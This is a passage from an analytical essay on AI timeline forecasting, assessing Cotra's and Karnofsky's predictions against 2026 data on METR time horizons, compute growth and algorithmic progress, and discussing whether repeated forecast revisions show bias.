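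Cotra's argument depends on agents succeeding "consistently". Twelve tasks of 80 hours each add up to about half a year of full-time work. An agent with a 99% success rate on such tasks has an 89% chance of completing all 12. At 50%, the rate METR uses for its headline figure, the chance is about one in 4,000. Agents that noticed their failures and tried again would do better, but a 50% horizon of 80 hours would not by itself be enough for Cotra's argument.

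Cotra doubted that the extreme version would fully work. Human teams benefit when everyone understands a project's wider purpose, which a list of assignments doesn't fully convey. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed this understanding might take two months. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team, and the approach might work for surprisingly many projects.

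A colleague of Cotra's, whom she calls Tom, had suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would take to finish it. METR's existing tasks range from one second to perhaps 20 hours, and a team would need about as long as one person to do them, but it would finish larger projects sooner. The length of the tasks an AI system can complete might then grow steadily when measured in team time but rise sharply when measured in one person's time, which would make METR's usual measure very hard to forecast. The argument is more convincing for software that people can specify and test than for work in which the next step depends on a discovery. Cotra thought a mathematician's year-long struggle with a hard conjecture might really be a year-long task.

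The new evidence did not raise Cotra's probability that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026 above the 10% in her January post. Several forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, had since told her that 10% seemed a bit high, but she now thought it was about right again. In her view, even predicting that AI would automate all software engineering by December required an aggressive reading of the evidence, and AI research also takes judgement and creativity, in which models still seemed worse than people. She considered full automation much more likely within three or five years, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that would rule it out in the near future.

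### The 2026 predictions so far

Cotra's forecasts apply to 31 December, so the figures available in early October don't settle them.

| Measure | January level | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours, revised in March to over 100 | At least 16 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 167 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | About $135 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone |

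METR may never be able to tell whether Cotra's time-horizon forecast was right. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Cotra had predicted this difficulty. Her original median was for METR to report a time horizon of 24 hours, while her March figure was for what agents could actually do, whether or not METR could measure it.

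OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 167 on the index, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model, two points below Cotra's median forecast. At the rate Epoch AI had measured since September 2024, 14 points a year, the best score would reach about 171 or 172 by the end of the year. New models arrive at irregular intervals, so her median could still prove exactly right.

Revenue has probably beaten Cotra's median already. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. These figures are uncertain and from different months, but together they exceed her forecast even without xAI. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review recorded on 3 July, Wiblin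 expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to exceed $200 billion by the end of the year. If he is right, Cotra will have underestimated revenue by nearly half for the second year running, though the result would still fall inside her 80th percentile.

Her prediction about mathematical research also looks doubtful. Wiblin counted an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry among the year's main evidence. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not yet made public, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Cotra's test requires AI to write the whole paper from scratch to the standard of a top journal, but at least one of the 722 may well pass.

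There is much less sign that AI research has been fully automated. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to classify which work Claude had led. Cotra's test requires a company to keep at least three quarters of its speed after dismissing all its researchers and engineers, and the share of work an AI leads doesn't measure how well it would do without them.

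Wiblin explained why success at programming may be a poor guide to that test. Programs are easy to check automatically, so companies can train models by rewarding correct work, and coding takes up less of the working day at AI companies as models do more of it. METR also times people who have never seen the code, and an employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth as long. METR's rule of thumb is that models always solve about a third of the tasks at their 50% horizon, sometimes solve another third and never solve the rest. More attempts would help with the tasks they sometimes solve, but a company without human staff could not complete the ones they never solve.

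### Karnofsky's move from 2060 to about 2031

Karnofsky has said much less about dates. In the second half of 2022 he wrote several posts in a style he called nearcasting, asking what AI companies and others should do if transformative AI arrived soon, in a world otherwise much like the present one. The assumption made questions of strategy more concrete. Someone with a median forecast of 2060 could also adopt it, so the posts don't show that his forecast had changed.

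Karnofsky was similarly unspecific in a 2023 conversation with Wiblin. Wiblin suggested that very strange things might be happening in 2027 or incredibly soon if growth became explosive, and Karnofsky answered, "Something like that, yeah." He was arguing that people should prepare for explosive progress, and he gave no probability for 2027.

Karnofsky's clearest statement came in December 2025, in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The commenter treats the 2021 forecasts as his own and mentions overseeing Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, which identifies him as Karnofsky. He pointed to one of his old posts as probably the best public description of what he believed in November 2021 and for several years before.

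That post gave the probabilities he published elsewhere that year, but it also explained how far he thought a reasonable person could depart from them:

| Transformative AI by | His probability in 2021 | Views he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | Up to 40% or 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two thirds | One third to 80% or 90% |

In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that he would struggle to understand someone who put the chance by 2036 above 50%. In December 2025 his own estimate was above 50% for 2036, and even for "2031 or so". This implies a median of about 2031 or slightly earlier, compared with 2060 four years before.

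He used the heading "AGI timelines" but compared the new number directly with his old ones for transformative AI, so he apparently had much the same event in mind. Still, his one-sentence remark is a weak basis for precise comparisons. He gave no new probability for 2060 or 2100 and did not say why or when he changed his mind. Most of the change could have happened in 2022, before ChatGPT, or in 2025.

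Karnofsky accepted that his earlier timelines might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. He said Kokotajlo had been more correct in an exchange between them, but defended himself by saying that very few people had published equally specific forecasts that looked better in hindsight.

He also argued that a poor forecast needn't lead to poor decisions. He had thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was plenty of reason to act urgently, and between 2016 and 2022 he had spent considerable time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years left. He doubted that following the people with the shortest timelines would have helped. Many of them had wanted more money for technical research on AI safety and less effort on policy, and some had wanted Open Philanthropy to spend as fast as it could. He thought following their advice would in many cases have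 been worse than what Open Philanthropy did, even if AGI turned out to be a year away.

His argument is reasonable, since a funder can prepare for an early date without considering it the most likely one, and it matches the reasoning in his 2016 post. But he was judging his own decisions, and how much he spent on each possibility would be better evidence than how much he thought about it.

### Employers and financial interests

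By March 2026 Cotra had left the funder that published her report and joined METR. She disclosed her new job when she called METR's software tasks some of the hardest and best available. The job gives her a close view of the evidence, but she now forecasts her employer's measurements and has a professional interest in their being taken seriously. She went against that interest when she warned that the Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain and that the idea of a time horizon might break down for long projects.

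Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, but he was already connected to it through his wife, Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, who previously worked at OpenAI. In posts on his Effective Altruism Forum profile, he disclosed that she owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI. She had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80% of her Anthropic shares, but had pledged none of her OpenAI shares. Karnofsky has acknowledged that the conflict of interest is important and may affect his views, but has objected to readers assuming that he agrees with Anthropic on any particular question.

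Anthropic's value depends partly on investors believing that powerful AI will arrive soon, so Karnofsky's household stands to gain if people accept a date like 2031. He may also know more than outsiders about how fast the company's models are improving. He gave no reasons for the new date, so readers can't tell how much of it is based on evidence they could check.

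## Where did the 2020 forecast go wrong?

In February 2026, Alexander checked Cotra's assumptions about growth against the six years of data since her forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review for Astral Codex Ten. He thought most of her framework had held up, because AI had improved mainly through growth in effective compute, as she expected. He thought her forecast date was too late mostly because she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3.

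Alexander took his numbers from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a later model by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson against data from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Cotra's and Davidson's assumption | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is 3.6 divided by 1.3, and it is a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice. Alexander thought Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, so they roughly foresaw the boom in data centres, but they did not allow for training runs getting longer each year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth.

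### One study of image recognition

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown published the image-recognition study behind Cotra's figure. They took six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it did as well as AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The compute this required halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

Cotra had some supporting evidence from outside machine learning. Commercial software for a class of optimisation problems had halved its running time every 13 months for 21 years. Christiano also told her about a 2013 study of six fields, which he thought was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She did not examine that study closely, because most of it predated the deep learning boom.

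Cotra then assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Researchers can work directly on a narrow problem with a clear score, but nobody had a transformative model to measure, so she expected such a model to benefit only indirectly from improvements. It might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the forecast.

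According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy, and researchers had already found most of the large efficiency gains. The most capable models had much more room for improvement. If he is right, Cotra adjusted in the wrong direction, because she expected slower progress on the harder problem.

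But the ImageNet estimate may itself have understated progress. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) mentions an Epoch AI analysis that estimated the halving time on the same benchmark at 10 months instead of 16. That is about 2.3-fold a year, more than halfway from Cotra's figure to the one for recent models.

### Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude

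Alexander describes the distance between the AI of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, or a factor of a trillion. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, closing that gap takes

12 / log₁₀ g years.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 | 2038 |
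| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

The same formula shows where the error in algorithmic progress came from. If Cotra had used the 16-month halving time without slowing it, the gap would have closed in 18 years instead of 22. With the 10-month estimate it would have closed in 15, and with Epoch AI's figure for recent models in 13. Slowing the halving time added nearly four years, starting from 16 months rather than 10 added about three, and the difference between image recognition and recent models added only about two.

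Constant growth is a simplification. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that investors can't sustain the current growth in training compute beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then, and that natural text for training will run out around the same time. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2029 and 3.6-fold a year after that, the gap closes in 2034 instead of 2032.

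A shortage of chips could slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need compute to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a standard economic model of research in which algorithmic efficiency A depends on the compute E that goes into experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

With positive β and λ, each percentage gain in efficiency takes more experimental compute (E) than the last. A constant rate of algorithmic progress therefore requires E to keep growing. If E grows half as fast, algorithmic efficiency will eventually grow half as fast too. So forecasters can't safely assume that algorithms will keep improving 3-fold a year after the growth in compute slows.

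Another obstacle in Cotra's own model was her limit on how far better algorithms could reduce each compute requirement. For the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement halved every two years but could fall only a thousandfold, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. At that rate it would reach the limit around 2040, when the largest budget, $181 billion, would buy only 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP at her prices. If the requirement instead fell 3-fold a year, it would reach the limit in 2026, but developers still couldn't afford the training until after 2040.

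Alexander writes that correcting Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations. For her most heavily weighted anchor, that is true only if her thousand-fold limit on total algorithmic progress is also removed. Three-fold progress a year from 2020 to 2026 amounts to a factor of about 700, close to that limit, so the limit may have been as serious a mistake as the rate she assumed.

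### Davidson's model and Crox's revision

In 2022 Cotra wanted to model progress in algorithms and chips as a response to investment, which Davidson did in his 2023 model. He assumed that spending would rise as AI became more valuable, and that AI would take over part of AI research before it could do everything. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that he kept Cotra's method for estimating how much training compute AGI requires and added the effects of automating research.

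Davidson estimated that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Between those two milestones, AI would do a growing share of AI research. He expected progress to be about 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in that research, and about 1.8 times as fast at 40%. In his simulations, this help cut the time between the milestones by a factor of about 2.5.

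Davidson's median requirement for AGI was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 30 times Cotra's medium-horizon figure, but his predicted date was still earlier than hers. Alexander gives a median of 2043 for Davidson's model and 2053 for Cotra's, while Crox describes Davidson's original prediction as around 2040.

Alexander says that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox also lowered the model's compute requirement. The faster growth rates alone moved his central run from 2040 to late 2034. He lowered the requirement because he thought the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson estimates that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Crox put the systems of 2024 at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and concluded that full automation would take 2 × 10³², one five-thousandth of Davidson's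 requirement.

The lower requirement alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox also worked out scenarios in which growth slowed and current AI was either more or less useful. His conservative scenario reached full automation around 2035 and his aggressive one in 2026, and he summarised the result as around 2030. He attributed about half of the change to the growth rates.

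So Crox's work supports only part of Alexander's diagnosis. Underestimating growth made the forecast too late, but the model gave 2030 only after Crox lowered its estimate of the compute AGI would take. He called that the more debatable change. It depends on the 2.5%, which he based on early tests of research tasks and interviews with researchers. He acknowledged that the share could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%.

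### Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo changed other inputs

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who later led Apollo Research, revised Cotra's model in 2022. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he wrote that he had collected his disagreements before seeing how they would change the forecast date, and that all but one made it earlier.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess, 2022 |
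|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |
| Speed of a transformative model compared with a brain | 10 times | about a third |
| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% |
| Weight on the genome anchor | 10% | 1% |
| Median date | about 2052 | about 2036 |

Hobbhahn thought a transformative model could be smaller than a brain because it can learn from far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. He considered the evolution anchor too high because modern training is much more efficient than natural selection and developers can build human knowledge into their systems. He also wanted to count improvements in specialised chips and the software that runs them, which studies of algorithms leave out.

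Alexander credits Hobbhahn with recognising that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. However, Hobbhahn's rate was only 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, roughly what the ImageNet study had found before Cotra adjusted it downward. He reached 2036 partly by assuming that the transformative model would be about 30 times slower than Cotra's and so need less compute to train. His personal median was 2041, to allow for wars, economic crises and other disruptions. By December 2023 he had moved it to 2030 or earlier. He had also withdrawn his concern about slower hardware progress, because he had reached it by ignoring the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips use.

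He also thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates of algorithmic and hardware progress, even though it spread the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude. Alexander agreed that using distributions for the growth rates might have revealed how much the forecast depended on them. It would also have given more weight to early dates. Cotra's model had put less than a 10% chance on AGI arriving as early as the median forecaster was predicting in 2026.

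Kokotajlo reached an even earlier date with Cotra's own spreadsheet. He later recalled setting every input to what seemed right to him and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky questioned whether he had fitted the inputs to a date he already found plausible, which Kokotajlo denied. Kokotajlo told Hadshar that changing the compute requirement alone was enough to get about 2030.

A forecast of 2030 doesn't show which input was wrong, because a small gap between available and required compute with slow growth can give the same date as a large gap with fast growth. Over ten years, effective compute grows by 5.6 orders of magnitude at 3.6-fold a year, and by 10.3 at 10.7-fold. The data now favour the faster rate, at which a gap of 5.6 orders would have closed in 2025. Kokotajlo used a wide distribution, so the absence of AGI in 2025 doesn't refute him, but it is evidence against combining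 the faster growth rate with the smallest compute requirements.

### How secure the diagnosis is

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than spending or the number of chips. Crox assumed that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year in his conservative scenario, and thought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might raise the rate to 10-fold. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would close in about 16 years at the lower rate and about 8 at the higher one, so the forecast date could be anywhere from 2028 to 2036.

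Some estimates are higher still. One analysis of how quickly developers catch up with an existing level of performance found a rate of about 60-fold a year. A critic replied that the result depended on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can easily look efficient compared with these two.

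A single growth factor may also be the wrong way to describe how algorithms improve. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, beats older designs at large scales but does worse at small ones. Other improvements help one model but not its successor. Gains from better training data can also be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. Epoch AI's 3-fold figure is therefore an average over many kinds of improvement, and it may not apply to the training of a transformative model.

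Alexander's figure for the original forecast, 3.6-fold growth a year, is uncertain too. Crox put the original growth rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold a year, and Cotra's long-run assumptions imply about 2.4-fold. At 2.4-fold, a twelve-order gap closes in about 32 years, which happens to match her model's median of 2052. Growth before 2025 was faster in her model because spending had to reach $1 billion that year. At the price she assumed for compute, GPT-3's compute would have cost about $3 million, so effective compute would have grown 5.5-fold a year up to 2025. An average such as 3.6 combines this early surge with the slower growth that followed, which makes her assumptions about later decades look less pessimistic than they were.

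Alexander also confuses two kinds of horizon. He notes that METR has found AI systems completing tasks that take people hours, and concludes that this rules out the anchor based on a horizon of seconds. But METR's figure describes what a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training. A language model can get feedback on every word it predicts and still learn to complete such tasks.

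METR's results may even support a short effective horizon, because developers trained these models mostly on short-horizon tasks. Reasoning models are a partial exception, since part of their training rewards only the answer at the end of a long series of steps. Still, the short-horizon anchor has not yet been tested. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training run of 2026 would be equivalent to about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. Cotra's 2020 median for the short-horizon anchor was about 10³¹ FLOP, some 22 times as much.

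This mistake doesn't affect Alexander's comparison of growth rates, but it weakens his claim that all three neural network anchors were wrong. He also played down the choice of horizon because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. That is reasonable for estimating the median date, but less so for estimating the chance of an early one. Cotra's medians for the short- and long-horizon anchors, about 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP, are seven orders of magnitude apart. Developers would take about 18 years to close that gap at 2.4-fold annual growth, and just under seven at 10.7-fold.

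The forecast is hard to judge mainly because transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander says 2030 matches current expectations, but many forecasters base those expectations on the same compute trends, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Data since 2020 can show that Cotra underestimated growth, but not how much compute a transformative model takes. If it takes far more than the middle anchors suggest, her date could still be more accurate than the corrected one.

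### Yudkowsky named the input but proposed a different remedy

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was implausibly slow, using AlphaGo and GPT-2 as examples. Progress of 3-fold a year compounds to a factor of about 59,000 over the ten years between 2006 and AlphaGo, instead of the 8 to 16 he derived from her rate. Over two years, roughly the period in his GPT-2 example, it compounds to 9 instead of 2. Nobody has shown that this recent rate applied to Go programs in 2006, but the corrected figure is much closer to his intuition.

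Yudkowsky was therefore right about which input was wrong and in which direction, but he did not propose a better yearly rate. He thought progress came from discoveries that made new things possible, and that a smooth curve for compute requirements described the wrong thing. Alexander's correction keeps the smooth curve and makes it steeper. If the data continue to fit that curve, they support Yudkowsky's complaint about Cotra's number but count against his wider objection to forecasting this way.

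The blogger Nostalgebraist had also noticed the weak input. Nostalgebraist mainly criticized the forecast for depending on computing power continuing to get cheaper, but mentioned in passing that Cotra took her figure for algorithmic progress from one paper on image classifiers and admitted to having done little research on it. Alexander did not understand at the time why this mattered, but he now thinks Nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

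Cotra moved her forecast to 2040 mainly because she lowered the compute requirement, not because she found this error. Like Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo, she moved the date closer without using a growth rate anywhere near Epoch AI's later figure.

### Do reasoning models count as a new paradigm?

Yudkowsky also expected AGI to come from methods not yet invented in 2020, unless it came very soon. The best candidate so far is the reasoning model. Developers train it with rewards for correct answers, and it uses extra compute each time it answers (test-time compute). Alexander dates the shift to reasoning models to 2024 and sees a bend in METR's time horizons around then. He doesn't think it amounts to the upheaval Yudkowsky predicted, because the relationship between effective compute and performance has mostly held.

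One critic of Alexander's review disagreed because AI had improved quickly even though training compute probably grew less than tenfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, compared with about a hundredfold between earlier generations. The critic thought this was the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since Cotra's forecast relied on training compute. Another commenter replied that test-time compute had provided about two years of progress at little cost but soon becomes more expensive than hiring people, so it can't replace growth in training compute for long.

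Whether reasoning models support Yudkowsky's criticism depends on how large a change that criticism required. They are a modest change compared with the rise of deep learning in the 2010s, because they still use deep learning and build on language models. But Yudkowsky had also said that a small improvement, such as a better way of training a network in pieces, could upset Cotra's calculation. Reasoning models meet that lower standard if they let developers reach a given ability with much less training.

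A compute-based forecast can still include methods that use extra compute when a model runs. Davidson included them in 2023, before they existed in their current form. He expected developers to have a lot of spare computing power for running models, and suggested using it to let a model reason in steps or to choose the best of many answers. He thought this alone could bring AGI forward by about five years if AGI took 10³⁶ FLOP to train. His approach treats these methods as a substitute for some training compute and leaves the rest of the forecasting model unchanged.

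Reasoning models also came too late to explain most of the error in Cotra's growth rate. Epoch AI's estimate of 3-fold algorithmic progress came from earlier models, and Crox used it without trying to account for reasoning models in detail. Alexander argues that Yudkowsky was still broadly right to expect an earlier date, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better first. Alexander thinks deep learning did succeed quickly, which Yudkowsky had doubted because he suspected that the GPT design would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Developers changed how they trained and used the models before anyone found out how far the original design could go.

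## Do repeated moves in one direction show that the first forecast was biased?

Cotra shortened her timelines in 2022 and again by January 2025, and Karnofsky also shortened his. These moves don't necessarily show that their first forecasts were biased. Under the rule Yudkowsky derived in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), someone who expects to raise a probability next year should raise it today. But the rule only concerns the average change in a probability, so it allows more movement in one direction than people often assume.

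### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster gives TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, and over the next year she will learn whether AI progress has stalled. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it won't, which would raise her probability to 17%. A stall must then lower it to 7%, because her possible future beliefs have to average out to her present one:

0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 7% = 15%.

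If a stall would leave her at 15%, the average would be 16.6% and her present figure would be too low. Economists and statisticians call a quantity a martingale if its present value equals its expected future value, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the result for the probability of any event.

The forecaster in this example is coherent even though she is 80% sure that she will soon raise her probability. Joe Carlsmith, whose study of the brain Cotra had used, makes the same point in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper, can be 99% sure of becoming more confident. They can't raise their confidence in advance, because there is a 1% chance that the newspaper will prove them completely wrong. So a series of small rises needn't indicate bias if a rare large fall was possible.

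Repeated increases in a forecast's probability are also normal if the event is coming. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) notes that when a hypothesis is true, each new observation raises its probability on average. If TAI will arrive by 2036, good forecasters should mostly become more confident of it, including those who started with a reasonable 15%.

### The median can drift

The rule doesn't apply to the median year, which is the number people usually quote. Suppose a forecaster gives TAI a 45% chance of arriving in 2035 and a 55% chance of arriving in 2060, and will find out next year which is right. Her median is 2060. It has a 45% chance of moving to 2035 and no chance of moving later, so on average she should expect it to fall by about 11 years. The rule does apply to her probability of TAI by 2036, which is 45% now. Next year it has a 45% chance of rising to 100% and a 55% chance of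 falling to zero, so its expected value is still 45%.

Each year that passes without TAI pushes the median later. In 2022 Cotra gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2026 and a 60% chance by 2050. If 2026 passed without TAI and she had learned nothing else, she would have to spread that first 10% proportionally over later dates. Her median would move from 2040 to about 2045, and her probability of TAI by 2036 would fall from 35% to 28%. A forecaster who keeps the same median for several years is therefore, in a sense, shortening her timelines.

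### How surprising were the moves?

The rule limits how likely a coherent forecaster is to make a large move. Suppose Cotra's 15% estimate had a chance q of ever reaching 35%. Even if the estimate fell to zero in every other case, q × 35% could not exceed 15%, so q is at most 0.15/0.35, or 43%. More generally, Carlsmith says that nobody should assign more than a 1/x chance to a probability growing x-fold.

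| Move | From | To | Greatest chance of it ever happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, TAI by 2036, 2020 to 2022 | 15% | 35% | 43% |
| Cotra, if she has since reached 50% | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| Karnofsky, TAI by 2036, 2021 to 2025 | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| TAI arrives by 2036 | 15% | 100% | 15% |

Cotra has not published a new number for TAI by 2036, so the second row is a guess. The guess is plausible given how early she expected AI to speed up AI research when she made her January 2025 forecast. Karnofsky had said "at least 10%", so his limit could be higher than 20%.

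The 43% covers the whole period up to 2036, but Cotra moved within two years. How likely that was depends on how much she expected to learn in that time. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) measures a forecaster's uncertainty as p × (1 − p), where p is her probability, and movement as the square of each change in p. If she is coherent, her total movement should equal, on average, the fall in her uncertainty.

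Cotra's uncertainty was 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.1275, and it will be zero once 2036 has passed. If she expected to learn at a steady pace, the average movement in each two-year period should have been about 0.016. Her rise of 20 percentage points was a movement of 0.2 squared, or 0.04, which is two and a half times as much. A standard inequality based on the average and spread puts the chance of a rise that large at no more than 28%. The 2022 move was therefore somewhat unusual for an unbiased forecaster, but events that unlikely are common.

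More moves are stronger evidence of bias only if they take the probability further. An unbiased forecast has at most a 43% chance of going from 15% to 35%, and then at most a 70% chance of going from 35% to 50%. Multiplying these gives 30%, the same limit as for a single jump from 15% to 50%. We also can't multiply Cotra's 30% by Karnofsky's 20% to get a 6% chance of both moves, because he had relied on her report and they were watching the same technology.

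*Logic of subjective probability* (2023) describes a test in which a sceptic bets against a forecaster at her own odds. The evidence against her is decisive if the sceptic's money grows more than a hundredfold, which has at most a 1% chance of ever happening if the forecaster is sound. Someone who bought a bet on TAI at Cotra's 15% and sold it at her 35% would have multiplied their money by 2.3. If they kept the bet instead and TAI arrived by 2036, they would multiply it by only 6.7. One question therefore can't produce decisive evidence against a forecast of 15%, whichever way it turns out.

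A better test would use many separate questions, and the pattern across those is less regular. Cotra was too optimistic about most AI benchmarks in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how analysts came to expect slower progress after seeing that much of reasoning models' improvement came from extra thinking time. But Cotra's time-horizon forecast for 2026 was too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that she had relied on the trend since 2019. In 2025 alone, horizons had doubled every three and a half months, which would have pointed to 54 hours by the end of 2026 instead of the 24 she forecast.

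Forecasters can repeatedly err in the same direction without being biased toward a particular answer. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay compared this with financial markets, whose forecasts of interest rates can look wrong in the same direction for years. When the underlying trend changes slowly, people who learn about it sensibly will lag behind and keep erring in the same direction until they catch up.

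### Changing one's mind without new evidence

These calculations assume that the forecaster changes her mind only when she observes something. Cotra attributed most of her 2022 revision to further thought and conversations with other people, and much less to events. A perfectly coherent forecaster would gain nothing from thinking longer, because she would already have drawn every conclusion her knowledge allowed. The 43% is therefore only a rough guide for anyone else.

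Carlsmith had made such a revision himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. By his own rule, he should have initially given an increase that large less than a 50% chance. He doubted that new evidence explained the change, and found an inconsistency in his original estimate. He had also given a 65% chance that AI advanced enough to cause the catastrophe would arrive, so he was implicitly about 92% confident that humanity would survive if it did. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than that confidence would justify.

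He thought he had treated AI as an abstraction and left his gut out of the estimate. Someone might give a 10% chance of catastrophe today, while also believing that the next big model has an 80% chance of being alarmingly clever and that they would then put the chance at 50%. If they would put it at 10% otherwise, their estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

Carlsmith recommends picturing the evidence one expects to see and asking what one would believe afterwards. He allows an exception for people who have reason to distrust their future judgment. For example, someone who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate of the risk before the flight.

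He also described cases in which people should expect to grow more worried about something that probably won't happen. In one, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. The passengers will find out a mile ahead whether there is a waterfall, which means there is an 80% chance that they will raise their estimate to 10%. Similarly, forecasters who expect AI to keep improving can expect to grow more worried each year that it does. But the predictable increase is small, and a passenger who jumps from 8% to 50% on learning there is a waterfall probably didn't believe the original 8%.

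The same exercise gives a mixed result for Cotra. The continued success of scaling, which she had expected, explains little of her increase. If she had expected in 2020 that more thinking would lead her to an earlier date, she should have changed her forecast right away, but she hadn't said she expected this.

Karnofsky had come closer to saying that the forecast was biased. In August 2021 he thought the date in Cotra's report was more likely to be too late than too early, but out of caution he kept his own dates close to hers. His view then is better evidence of bias than his later revision, because he saw the likely direction of the error beforehand.

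Day-to-day changes in mood also raise the limit on how likely a large move is. Cotra had said that her probabilities bounced around, which a strictly coherent forecaster shouldn't expect of their own. A commenter on *Predictable updating about AI risk* calculated that such a forecaster has at most a half-percent chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. People may remember different considerations on different days, as the researcher Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith. If Cotra could as easily have written 20% in 2020, her chance of reaching 35% would have been at most 57% instead of 43%.

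Carlsmith warned against using the rule to defend an old estimate. Someone who now believes 20% shouldn't lower that estimate just because their past self would have found such a change improbable. The past self may just have been wrong, and Carlsmith recommended saying "oops".

### The pressures Cotra described

In 2022 Cotra said she might be revising her forecast too slowly. A large revision would make people think less of her earlier judgement, while a small one preserved some hope that she had been right all along. She suspected this incentive was unconsciously influencing her.

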